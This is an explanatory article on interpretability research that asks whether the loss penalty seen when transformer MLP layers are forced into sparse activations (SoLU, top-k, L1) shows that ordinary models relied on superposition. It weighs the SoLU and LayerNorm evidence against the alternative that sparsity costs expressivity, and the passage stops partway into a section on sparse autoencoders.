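# Does a loss penalty from sparse MLP activations show that a transformer relied on superposition?

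## Features, neurons and what a loss penalty measures

A neural network layer uses superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internals to work out how it produces its outputs. If superposition is common, reading a network neuron by neuron will mostly fail, since few neurons stand for one thing. Some researchers have therefore trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, under rules that allow only a few neurons to be active at once. Some of the resulting models predicted text less well than ordinary ones. One interpretation of this loss penalty is that the ordinary models had relied on superposition, which the rules took away. Whether the penalty supports that interpretation depends on what it measures.

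### The MLP layer and its neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives at each position a probability for every possible next token. Inside a transformer each token has its own vector of numbers, the residual stream, to which successive layers add their outputs. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens. The MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron) that alternate with them work on each token's vector separately. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer adds to the vector x the quantity

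W_out f(W_in x)

The matrix W_in turns x into a longer list of numbers, commonly four times as long. The function f then acts on each number separately. In the original transformer, f was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. W_out brings the result back to the size of x. A neuron is one entry of the longer list after f has acted on it.

These entries are more likely to be individually meaningful than the entries of the residual stream. Only additions and matrix multiplications act on the residual stream (setting aside some rescaling), so one could multiply the whole stream by any invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the weights that read from it, and have a model with the same outputs but entirely different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect any one coordinate of the stream to mean anything. The same change is not possible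 inside an MLP layer because of f: rotating a vector and then applying ReLU gives a different answer from applying ReLU and then rotating. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a coordinate system a privileged basis. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

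A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". It is hard to define the term more precisely, and Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify. The second, any property people can understand, is too narrow because a network may track properties nobody has named. They tentatively chose the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. By that definition, a feature in superposition is one that would have had its own neuron in a large enough network.

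Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in activation space, where each neuron is an axis. A layer's activations on a given token are then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. This picture is an approximation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists many representations that do not fit it, but researchers debating superposition mostly take it for granted.

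A layer with n neurons has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, a readout of any overlapping feature picks up some of it too.

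A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, whatever the cause, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They distinguish polysemanticity, which one observes by examining the inputs that excite a neuron, from superposition, a hypothesis that would explain the observation by how the network represents features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons don't imply more features than neurons, because features with perpendicular directions also produce them if those directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

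### Three features on two neurons

For example, three features, A, B and C, can share two neurons with their directions 120 degrees apart, A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature is either off or on at strength 1. To read a feature back, we multiply each neuron's value by the matching entry of the feature's direction, add the products, and apply ReLU to the sum.

| Features that are on | Neuron values | Sums for A, B, C | Readings after ReLU |
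|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, the readings are exactly right. A interferes with B and C, but the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it. With two features on, each reads at half strength. With all three on, the directions cancel, leaving the layer in the same state as when none are on, so no readout could tell the two cases apart. Both neurons are polysemantic, because all three features move the first and B and C move the second.

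Whether sharing neurons is better than dropping a feature depends on how often features are on together. Suppose each is on for one input in a hundred, independently of the others. Two or more are then on together for about 3 inputs in 10,000. The alternative to sharing is to give A and B a neuron each and drop C, which causes an error whenever C is on, for 100 inputs in 10,000. The expected squared error from dropping C is about 66 times that from sharing. If each feature were on half the time, dropping C would be the better choice. In general, the error from dropping a feature grows with the probability p that it is on, while the error from sharing grows roughly with p², the probability that two features are on together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of two features on a single dimension and get an error of p for dropping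 one feature and 2p² for keeping both. Features may also rarely be on together because they belong to different subjects. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, imagine "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" sharing dimensions because the two almost never appear in the same text.

Gradient descent finds such arrangements in toy networks. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

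The example differs from an MLP layer in two ways. Its two values can be negative, unlike a ReLU neuron's output, so an actual layer would need a different arrangement. The filtering in a transformer also happens at the nonlinearities of later layers that receive the output of W_out.

### Constraints on active neurons

The inference moves between two meanings of "sparse". Features are sparse when each is rarely present in the text, and superposition then causes little interference. Activation sparsity means that only a small share of neurons is active on any one token. A network can have sparse features without sparse activations. In the example above, a single rare feature, B, moves both neurons, and if every feature in a wide layer were spread over hundreds of neurons, a few features would switch on a large part of the layer. Activation sparsity is used against superposition because limiting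 the number of active neurons should penalise this spreading and push each feature towards a few neurons of its own.

Ordinary training already produces some activation sparsity. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without any pressure to be sparse, only 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active. A sparsity constraint is any change to the architecture or training that forces or rewards more sparsity.

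An L1 penalty adds the sum of the activations' absolute values, multiplied by a weight λ, to the training loss. Training with a larger λ drives more activations to zero. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) varies λ to trace this effect.

Top-k keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero, so the experimenter directly chooses the number of active neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a grid of models that differ in MLP width and in the number of neurons active at once, with settings including 8 and 64.

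SoLU, the softmax linear unit, replaces f with x times softmax(x). Softmax turns the list of values into positive shares that add up to one, with the larger values taking most of the total, so large activations suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal spread evenly as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size, while (4, 0, 0, 0) barely changes. Unlike top-k, SoLU makes the suppressed activations small without making them exactly zero.

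### Splitting the penalty

Researchers score language models by cross-entropy loss. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, meaning the one that came next in the text. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, measured in nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 5% would have a loss of about 3 nats. The loss penalty of a sparsity constraint is the constrained model's loss minus that of a dense baseline, a model trained without the constraint. A penalty of 0.05 nats means that the probability the constrained model gives to the correct token is, on a geometric average, about 5% lower than the baseline's.

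Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in model size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that doubling a model's parameters multiplies its loss by about 0.95, provided that data and training time are ample. So if a dense model has a loss of 3 nats, a constrained model with a penalty of about 0.16 nats performs like a dense model half the size. Some experimenters report the penalty as an effective model size, which is the size of the dense baseline that would reach the same loss. Elhage and colleagues, for example, found that SoLU, used on its own, made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller.

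A high loss can have more than one cause, and so can a difference between two losses. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, divides a transformer's loss into three parts. The first is the entropy of the text, which is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The paper's fitted estimate of this is 1.69 nats. The second is how much higher the loss would be for the best possible transformer of the given size. The third is how much the trained transformer's loss exceeds that of the best possible one because it was trained for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.

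The same accounting works for a comparison. Write T for the loss a model reaches in training and B for the best loss that any setting of its weights could reach. The entropy of the text is common to both models and cancels, which leaves

T_sparse − T_dense = (B_sparse − B_dense) + [(T_sparse − B_sparse) − (T_dense − B_dense)]

The first bracket on the right is the expressivity gap, the part of the penalty that would remain if both models were trained perfectly. The square bracket is the optimisation gap, the difference between the two models in how far training leaves each from its best. Learning theorists would divide the optimisation gap further, into error from having a finite sample and error from an algorithm that stops before it has fitted that sample. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added the second kind of error to the standard analysis. Both count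 as shortfalls of training here.

The definition of B depends on how sparsity is imposed. An L1 penalty changes which networks training favours, but not which networks are available. The best constrained solution is then the network with the lowest sum of loss and penalty, scored on its loss alone, and it can never beat the best dense network. Top-k and SoLU change the function that the layer computes. This makes some networks unavailable and others newly available, so the definition allows the expressivity gap to be negative. The optimisation gap can have either sign under any of the three methods.

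Only the two T's are measurable. Suppose the dense baseline reaches 3.00 nats and the constrained model 3.08, a penalty of 0.08. If the best attainable losses are 2.90 and 2.98, both runs fell short by 0.10 and the whole penalty is an expressivity gap. If they are 2.90 and 2.91, the expressivity gap is 0.01 and the other 0.07 comes from the constrained model being harder to train, perhaps because many of its neurons stopped activating early on. The reported losses are the same in both cases. If the constraint removes superposition, any resulting increase in the best attainable loss is part of the expressivity gap, but so is any increase from other things the constrained layer can no longer compute.

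### What "relied on" could mean

The experiment also compares two separately trained models, rather than one model with and without superposition. Even if both start from the same random weights, they train under different conditions from the first step. The constrained model may therefore end up with different features, a different distribution of computation across its layers, and a different use of attention. Shi and colleagues define a closer measure, "superposition benefit", for toy codes whose features are known in advance. It is the reconstruction error of the best code with perpendicular directions, at the same width, minus the error of the code being assessed. This difference cannot be calculated for a language model because nobody has a list of its features.

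To say that the dense baseline relied on superposition can accordingly mean three things of increasing strength.

1. Superposition was present. The baseline's MLP layers represented more features than they had neurons.
2. Superposition lowered the loss. Had the same layers been unable to give features overlapping directions, the baseline would have predicted text less well, even after training had made the best of what remained.
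3. The loss penalty measures by how much. If the penalty is 0.08 nats, superposition was worth 0.08 nats to the baseline.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it. A layer could contain overlapping features but perform just as well without them. If superposition lowers the loss by 0.05 nats, the penalty could still be 0.08 because the constraint also did other damage, or 0.02 because much of the superposition survived it.

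## The case that the penalty reveals superposition

The argument goes back to *Softmax Linear Units*, in which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to build transformers whose neurons people could understand. They suspected that superposition made ordinary neurons hard to interpret, so they designed the activation function SoLU to discourage it. Transformers with SoLU predicted text considerably worse than ordinary ones, but the deficit disappeared when the team added a LayerNorm to every MLP layer. LayerNorm recentres each token's activation vector and rescales it to a standard size. The team came to believe that it had restored performance at least partly by letting superposition back in. If they were right, performance fell when superposition was suppressed and recovered when it returned, which is stronger evidence than the penalty alone.

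### How SoLU shrinks spread-out features

The ordinary transformers in this work used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to x times sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid function turns a single number into a share between 0 and 1. SoLU puts softmax in the sigmoid's place. Under GeLU a neuron's output depends only on its own input. Under SoLU it also depends on the inputs to the other neurons, because they all compete for the same total:

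SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

Three inputs to a layer of four neurons show the effect.

| Input | Softmax shares | SoLU output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | 0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024 | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017 | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the first row, the large entries go from four times the size of the small ones to eighty times. The other two rows compare a feature on one neuron, which keeps 95% of its size, with a feature spread across all four, which keeps 25%. These percentages are the same when the two signals start at equal length. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) is as long as (4, 0, 0, 0), but SoLU reduces its length from 4 to 1. In general, a feature spread evenly over all n neurons of a layer shrinks by a factor of n, since each neuron gets a share of 1/n. When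 a strong signal from a feature matters, the network therefore does better to put that feature on one neuron.

In a layer of realistic width, that neuron must also be very active. If the other 2,047 neurons in a layer are at zero, an activation of 4 gets less than 3% of the softmax total, and an activation of 10 gets about 91%. SoLU therefore changes the scale of a layer's activations as well as their arrangement, and the change in scale alone could affect training.

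### The penalty and its removal

The 30–50% reduction in effective model size under SoLU alone came from preliminary experiments, in which Elhage and colleagues also found that neurons seemed much more interpretable. The reduction was greater in larger models. By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a reduction of 30–50% would raise a loss of 2 nats by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 nats. The team had expected a penalty and considered it exactly what one should see if superposition were real, since discouraging superposition ought to harm prediction. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same company, reports that the researchers had at first thought models without superposition might be possible, but with a much higher loss.

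They added the LayerNorm, directly after SoLU, for a different reason. They thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make optimisation easier. With it in place, they trained pairs of SoLU models and GeLU baselines at sizes from one layer and about 10 million parameters to 64 layers and about 50 billion, each roughly four times the one before. At every size, the SoLU model performed like a baseline 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. In most pairs, the losses differed by no more than 0.01 nats and were between 1.6 and 3 nats. The largest SoLU model performed like a baseline 1.01 times its size, and the team thought all these differences were probably noise.

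Seven sets of test questions gave similar results, with no overall trend, though the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and the baselines better at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Both kinds of model used hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) that the team had taken from earlier baselines and not adjusted for SoLU, so any unfairness in the comparison probably worked against SoLU. The result that SoLU with a LayerNorm matches the baseline is solid, at least for this architecture and training data. The figure of 30–50% for SoLU alone comes from the preliminary stage and is much rougher.

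### How a LayerNorm could let superposition back in

LayerNorm subtracts from each entry of a vector the mean of all the entries, then divides by their standard deviation. (It also applies a learned scale and offset to each entry, which make no difference here.) Let Z be the sum of exp(x_j) over all the neurons in the layer. SoLU(x) is then x exp(x) / Z, with x and exp(x) multiplied entry by entry, and Z is a single positive number for the whole token. Dividing a vector by Z divides its mean and its standard deviation by Z as well, so

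LN(SoLU(x)) = [x exp(x)/Z − mean(x exp(x))/Z] / [std(x exp(x))/Z] = LN(x exp(x))

LayerNorm cancels Z, except for a very slight error from the tiny constant it adds to the standard deviation. So, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a model trained with x exp(x) in place of SoLU would behave identically. Dividing by Z made the neurons compete and shrank (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. Without that division, x exp(x) still favours large entries over small ones on the same token, but it no longer penalises a token whose activity is spread out.

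For example, suppose that the first of four neurons represents only feature P, and feature Q is spread equally across the third and fourth.

| Features that are on | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Q | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.37, 0.37) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| P and Q | (4, 0, 1, 1) | (3.58, 0, 0.04, 0.04) | (1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57) |

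After SoLU, the vector for Q is about a seventh as long as the vector for P. LayerNorm rescales both to a length of 2, so Q reaches the rest of the network at full strength. When P is on too, Q almost disappears. The gap between the second neuron and the last two falls from 2 to 0.03.

Elhage and colleagues conjectured that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present. The team described superposition as being "smuggled through" in small activations. How much a network could gain this way depends on how many tokens lack a strong neuron-aligned feature. It also depends on how a feature's activation is spread across neurons. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which turns an exactly even signal such as (1, 1, 1, 1) into zeros, so it can scale only an uneven signal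 back up.

### Looking for the smuggled features

The algebra shows that smuggling is possible. To test whether it happens, Elhage and colleagues collected passages that activated various neurons to different degrees, and compared the neurons' activations before and after the LayerNorm. After the LayerNorm, neurons that had seemed to stand for one thing responded to many more unrelated passages, especially when the neurons were only slightly active. One author then examined a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right", mostly where they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples, from before and after the LayerNorm, by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm. He knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, and the paper calls the exercise informal,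 but the team thought the effect too striking to be an artefact.

This is good evidence that rescaled activations carry something besides the features visible in SoLU's output, but weaker evidence that the model depends on it. If a neuron is ever slightly active for unrelated reasons, rescaling will enlarge some of those activations whether or not later computation uses them. To show that smuggling affects the loss, one would have to remove the weak activations and measure how much worse the model predicts.

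Nanda (2023), in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open problems, suggested ways to look for smuggling in a one-layer SoLU language model he had trained. One was to find tokens on which a neuron is weak before the LayerNorm but contributes strongly to the model's prediction. Another was to find tokens on which the MLP layer contributes strongly although no single neuron does. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the "Smearing" Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, tried versions of these tests at a hackathon. They took the weakest tenth of activations at each position, replaced their post-LayerNorm values with a neutral value, and measured the change in loss. No group of weak but important activations stood out. At positions where the layer mattered but no neuron was unusually active, they found that the LayerNorm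 did not enlarge activations more than elsewhere.

They found no compelling evidence of smuggling and considered the question open, but warned that they had worked quickly and had not checked the results carefully. The null result is weak evidence against smuggling anyway, because testing activations one at a time is a poor way to find a feature that, on this hypothesis, is spread thinly over many neurons. Still, the direct evidence for smuggling is mostly one informal comparison.

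### Whether SoLU neurons were easier to interpret

The case also depends on SoLU having reduced the sharing of neurons. Elhage and colleagues tested this by having some of the authors rate neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, the rater had a minute or two to read around 20 passages that strongly activated it and look for a rule. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, the raters judged 60 neurons from the baseline and 60 from the SoLU model.

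In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in the baselines to about 60% with SoLU. At 64 layers, it was 33% in the baseline and 42% with SoLU. The first difference is far larger than chance would produce with so many neurons, but the second is about as large as its standard error. "Softmax Linear Units" suggests that neurons in the largest model might represent subtler things that a rater would not recognise in two minutes, or that SoLU might have less effect at that size.

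In the small models, the team could also check some interpretations by looking at how a neuron affected the output. One neuron in the one-layer model was active on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of seemingly random letters and digits. A neuron in a one-layer model affects only the output, so the team could read off which tokens it made more or less likely. This one raised the probability of mixed-case fragments like those in base64 and lowered that of common English words.

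The ratings support the case less than the 25-point gap suggests, because they come from models whose extra LayerNorm removed the loss penalty. For the SoLU-only models, which had the penalty, the paper reports only a preliminary impression that the neurons seemed much more interpretable. The raters also looked at activations before the LayerNorm, where smuggled features would be too small to notice. The LayerNorm itself seemed to make neurons easier to interpret, even though the argument holds that it brings superposition back. The team rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, and its score fell about halfway between those of the baseline and the SoLU model.

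The authors later lost confidence in the measure. In a note added to the paper, they explained that a neuron's strongest activations show only whether it represents one thing when it is very active. They had hoped this would be a guide to the rest of the neuron's behaviour, but further experiments made them doubt it, particularly for models designed to make large activations clean, such as those using SoLU. The ratings do show that SoLU changed which features produced the strongest activations, but they do not show whether the layers represented fewer features per neuron.

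### Why a network would gain from superposition

Discouraging superposition can raise the loss only if superposition was helping, and it is not obvious that superposition helps an MLP layer. The toy network that packed five features into two dimensions only had to store existing features, whereas an MLP layer has to compute new features from old ones. Nanda thought that models seemed to do this in superposition, but he doubted that it clearly helped them, because nonlinearities greatly increase the interference between features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues gave a small example of a network that computed the absolute values of its inputs in superposition. They guessed that real networks do something similar on a large scale, each roughly simulating a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron.

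*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the savings can be very large. Its basic task is to determine, for every pair of m on-or-off features, whether both are on. The obvious method uses one neuron for each pair to compute ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if a and b are both 1 and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features this takes 499,500 neurons.

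Their alternative is to have each neuron read a random subset of the features, add them up and subtract 1, so that it is active whenever at least two features in its subset are on. Suppose there are 2,000 neurons and each reads a random tenth of the 1,000 features. About 20 neurons will read both A and B, and their average activation shows whether A and B are on together. If only A and B are on, all 20 neurons have an activation of 1, so the average is 1. If only A and C are on, only the two or so of those 20 that also read C are active, so the average is about 0.1. So 2,000 neurons can approximately indicate, for each of the 499,500 pairs, whether both features are on.

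The method depends on few features being on at once. If A is on with nine others but not B, the average for A and B comes to about 0.9, which looks like a yes. For a fixed limit on how many features are on, however, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of m. When the input features are themselves in superposition it grows faster, but still more slowly than m. (The paper's abstract gives about m^(2/3) neurons for this case and its theorem about √m.)

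A limit on active neurons would damage this kind of computation. In the example, each neuron reads 100 features and so responds to 4,950 different pairs, which means no single neuron can identify the pair that is on. The combined activity of the 20 neurons that read both A and B identifies it. A top-k rule that kept one of the 20 would leave thousands of pairs indistinguishable. SoLU would keep all 20, but because they are equally active, each would get at most a twentieth of the softmax total, and the whole signal would shrink accordingly.

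*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a limit on how many features a network can compute in superposition. It considers networks that can compute any list of m′ pairwise ANDs, given suitable weights. Each list needs different weights, and there are so many lists that specifying one takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). This means that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. The paper also gives a construction that nearly reaches this limit, using about √m′ log m′ neurons. Representing m′ features without computing them can take far fewer neurons, on the order of log m′.

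These bounds suggest why SoLU alone might have hurt larger models more. If every feature has its own neuron, doubling a layer's width doubles the number of features it can compute. With superposition, doubling the width can nearly quadruple that number, so a wider layer could lose more features if SoLU suppresses superposition. But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The bounds concern on-off features and very large networks, and they ignore constant factors. A wider layer also has more neurons competing in the softmax, which could hurt large models for reasons unrelated to superposition.

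Neither construction shows that training finds such solutions. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains approximate answers for all the pairs, which suitable output weights can extract, so training might need to make only small changes. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 rarely active inputs. The network appeared to learn all 100 functions by using a small set of neurons for each input, with the sets overlapping. To get this result, they trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the usual square, which penalises a few large errors more heavily relative to many small ones. Language models train on cross-entropy, and this experiment doesn't show whether that loss favours such solutions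 on real text.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument has six premises.

1. An MLP layer can lower its loss by computing more features than it has neurons, provided that few of them are on at once.
2. SoLU makes this costly because it shrinks activity spread over many neurons much more than activity on one.
3. Transformers with SoLU alone predicted text like ordinary transformers 30–50% smaller.
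4. A LayerNorm after SoLU enlarges the spread-out activity again, so superposition becomes affordable.
5. With the LayerNorm, SoLU transformers predicted text as well as ordinary ones.
6. Nothing else that SoLU takes away and the LayerNorm gives back explains both the deficit and the recovery.

Therefore, ordinary transformers predict text as well as they do partly because they use superposition.

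Most of the argument's force comes from the recovery in premise 5. Premise 3 alone would persuade few people, since replacing a well-tested activation function with an untuned one is likely to raise the loss whether or not the model relied on superposition. The recovery narrows the possible causes a good deal. A LayerNorm can use only what SoLU passes to it, so SoLU cannot have raised the loss by destroying information the model needed. The cause must be something that recentring and rescaling the activations could repair.

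Superposition could explain the loss penalty, but so could the scale of the activations, which is why the team originally added the LayerNorm. Premise 6 rules out scale without evidence. The published loss curves do not distinguish between the two explanations because they include no GeLU model with the same extra LayerNorm.

Even if all six premises are true, they support only the claim that superposition lowered the loss, not the stronger claim that it was worth 30–50% of a model's size. Elhage and colleagues did not make the stronger claim. They called their results "moderate evidence" for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons, and the recovery in particular "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for it.

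## The view that the penalty reflects lost expressivity

A limit on active neurons discourages superposition, but it also stops a layer from computing many functions that don't depend on features sharing neurons. If some of those functions help predict text, the loss will rise whether or not the dense baseline used superposition. On this view, the penalty still reflects an expressivity gap, but the gap comes from losing those functions rather than from losing superposition.

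This view serves mainly as a null hypothesis to rule out before attributing the penalty to superposition. People who build sparse models often take it for granted. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) apply a top-k rule with k = 64 to the hidden states of whole transformer layers, but leave the last two layers dense to retain "full expressivity". In a footnote to *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues remark that one could replace any neural network with a linear regression, which would be easy to interpret but would probably perform very badly. That poor performance would not show that the original network had relied on superposition.

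### A penalty without superposition

Suppose a layer has 100 features and 100 neurons, one for each feature. Each feature is on with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Its neuron's activation is 1 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off, and the layer's output should reproduce all 100 values. Every neuron is monosemantic and no feature directions overlap, so the layer has no superposition. Without a sparsity constraint, the squared error is zero.

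About 30 neurons are active on a typical input. A top-10 rule keeps ten of them and sets the other 20 or so to zero. Each discarded feature adds 1 to the squared error, so the expected error rises from 0 to about 20. This is only slightly better than the error of 21 from a layer that ignores its input and outputs 0.3 for every feature.

Retraining would recover part of this, and the expressivity gap is only the part that retraining could never recover. For example, the layer could learn to output 0.22 for each feature whose neuron is at zero, which is the best guess because about 20 of those 90 features are on. This would lower the error to about 15.6. Other weights might lower it further, but none can remove it, because the output is always a constant plus a weighted sum of at most ten of the neurons' output vectors. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten neurons from 100, and the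 sums for each choice can match at most 2¹⁰ on-off patterns exactly. The layer can therefore reproduce at most about 2 × 10¹⁶ of the 10³⁰ possible patterns. Even if those were the most common patterns, they would cover fewer than one input in a thousand.

SoLU has a milder effect on the same layer, and a LayerNorm largely reverses it. Suppose each active neuron has an input of 4 and each inactive one an input of 0. With 30 features on, SoLU turns each 4 into about 0.13, because 30 neurons divide the softmax total. Larger output weights could make up for the average shrinkage, but no fixed weight is right for both 20 features, where the value is 0.19, and 40, where it is 0.10. After a LayerNorm, the gap between active and inactive neurons is 2.5 with 20 features on and 2.0 with 40, so a nearly twofold variation shrinks to about 20%. The layer therefore does worse under SoLU and recovers with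 LayerNorm, although none of its features overlap. This example shows that the recovery can have a cause other than superposition, but not that SoLU transformers lost performance in this way.

The damage in these examples comes from the number of features that are on, not just the number of active neurons. A layer without superposition can also have every neuron active if its features are perpendicular to each other but at an angle to the neuron axes. Imposing top-k on such a layer after training would ruin it. Training the layer under top-k could instead rotate the feature directions to line up with the neurons, and it would then lose nothing if few features were on at once. Realignment cannot help the layer with 100 features, because its features already line up with the neurons.

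### What a layer loses when few neurons are active

Some useful quantities are sums over many neurons. Suppose a layer estimates how formal a text is by counting how many of 30 weak cues appear, each with its own detector neuron. A top-10 activation keeps at most ten neurons active, so the count stops at ten, and a text with 12 cues gets the same score as one with 28.

Smooth functions can also take many neurons, because each ReLU neuron adds only one bend to the layer's output. To approximate x² between 0 and 1, one can use

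0.1 ReLU(x) + 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.9)

which is never off by more than 0.0025. At x = 1, all ten neurons are active and the sum is 1. If only the three largest activations survive, it is 0.44. All ten neurons serve one function of one variable, so there is no superposition here to remove.

Extra width would not solve this problem for a ReLU layer whose weights had to keep at most k neurons active at once. Every neuron that bends the curve somewhere between 0 and 1 is active at one end of that range, so at most 2k neurons can bend it there. A top-k rule is more flexible, because picking the largest activations is itself a nonlinear operation. Even a top-1 rule can approximate x² if each of ten neurons computes a different tangent to the curve. All the tangents lie on or below the curve, so the largest at any point, which the rule picks, is also the closest.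 With evenly spaced tangents, the error is again at most 0.0025. This method works so well because x² curves upwards everywhere, but it shows that deleting neurons from a dense solution can exaggerate what a top-k layer has lost.

Top-k also restricts how a layer responds to small changes in its input. As *Sparse Transformer* notes, the output of a top-k MLP is a weighted sum of k vectors, one for each active neuron. Write w_i for the row of W_in that feeds neuron i, v_i for the column of W_out that it multiplies, and A for the set of active neurons. If f is ReLU and a small change Δx leaves A the same, the output changes by

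Σ_{i in A} v_i (w_i · Δx)

The matrix that multiplies Δx is a sum of at most k rank-one matrices, so its rank is at most k. With k = 64 and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers, the layer responds to changes along at most 64 independent directions, and changes along the other 960 don't affect its output. A layer with 900 active neurons could respond to changes along as many as 900 directions.

This limit applies to each token separately. Other tokens can activate other neurons, so across a whole text the layer can respond to every direction. The residual stream also carries x past the layer unchanged. Low rank therefore matters only where the layer should make more than k independent adjustments to the same token. SoLU does not impose this limit because it leaves the suppressed activations small but not zero.

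*Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for ReLU layers with n on-off inputs and s neurons, at most k of which are active at once. The result concerns sensitivity, which for a yes-or-no function is the number of inputs that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all settings of the inputs. Parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are on, has sensitivity n because every flip changes the answer. For weights of bounded size, the sensitivity of a layer with at most k active neurons grows no faster than k⁴√n log(ns). Such a layer cannot compute the parity of all its inputs once n is large enough, whereas an unrestricted layer can do so with about n neurons. However, the bound is too loose to be very informative about real models. Even without the constants and the logarithm, at k = 10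 it rules out parity only for more than 100 million inputs.

The paper also shows that a layer of s neurons with only one active at a time can compute any function of log₂ s on-off inputs, by assigning one neuron to each combination of inputs. Computing the parity of ten inputs this way takes 1,024 neurons, compared with about ten in an unrestricted layer. Extra width might therefore make up for some lost expressivity in a language model too. Awasthi and colleagues prove that when s is much larger than kn, the restricted layers require fewer training examples than unrestricted ones, so a constraint could widen the expressivity gap while narrowing the optimisation gap.

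### Signals that are active on much of the text

The constraint harmed the layer with 100 features so much because each feature was active 30% of the time. The best evidence that language models have such features comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction has a latent, a number that gives its strength on the current token. Training favors using few latents at once, but some are still active on a large share of tokens.

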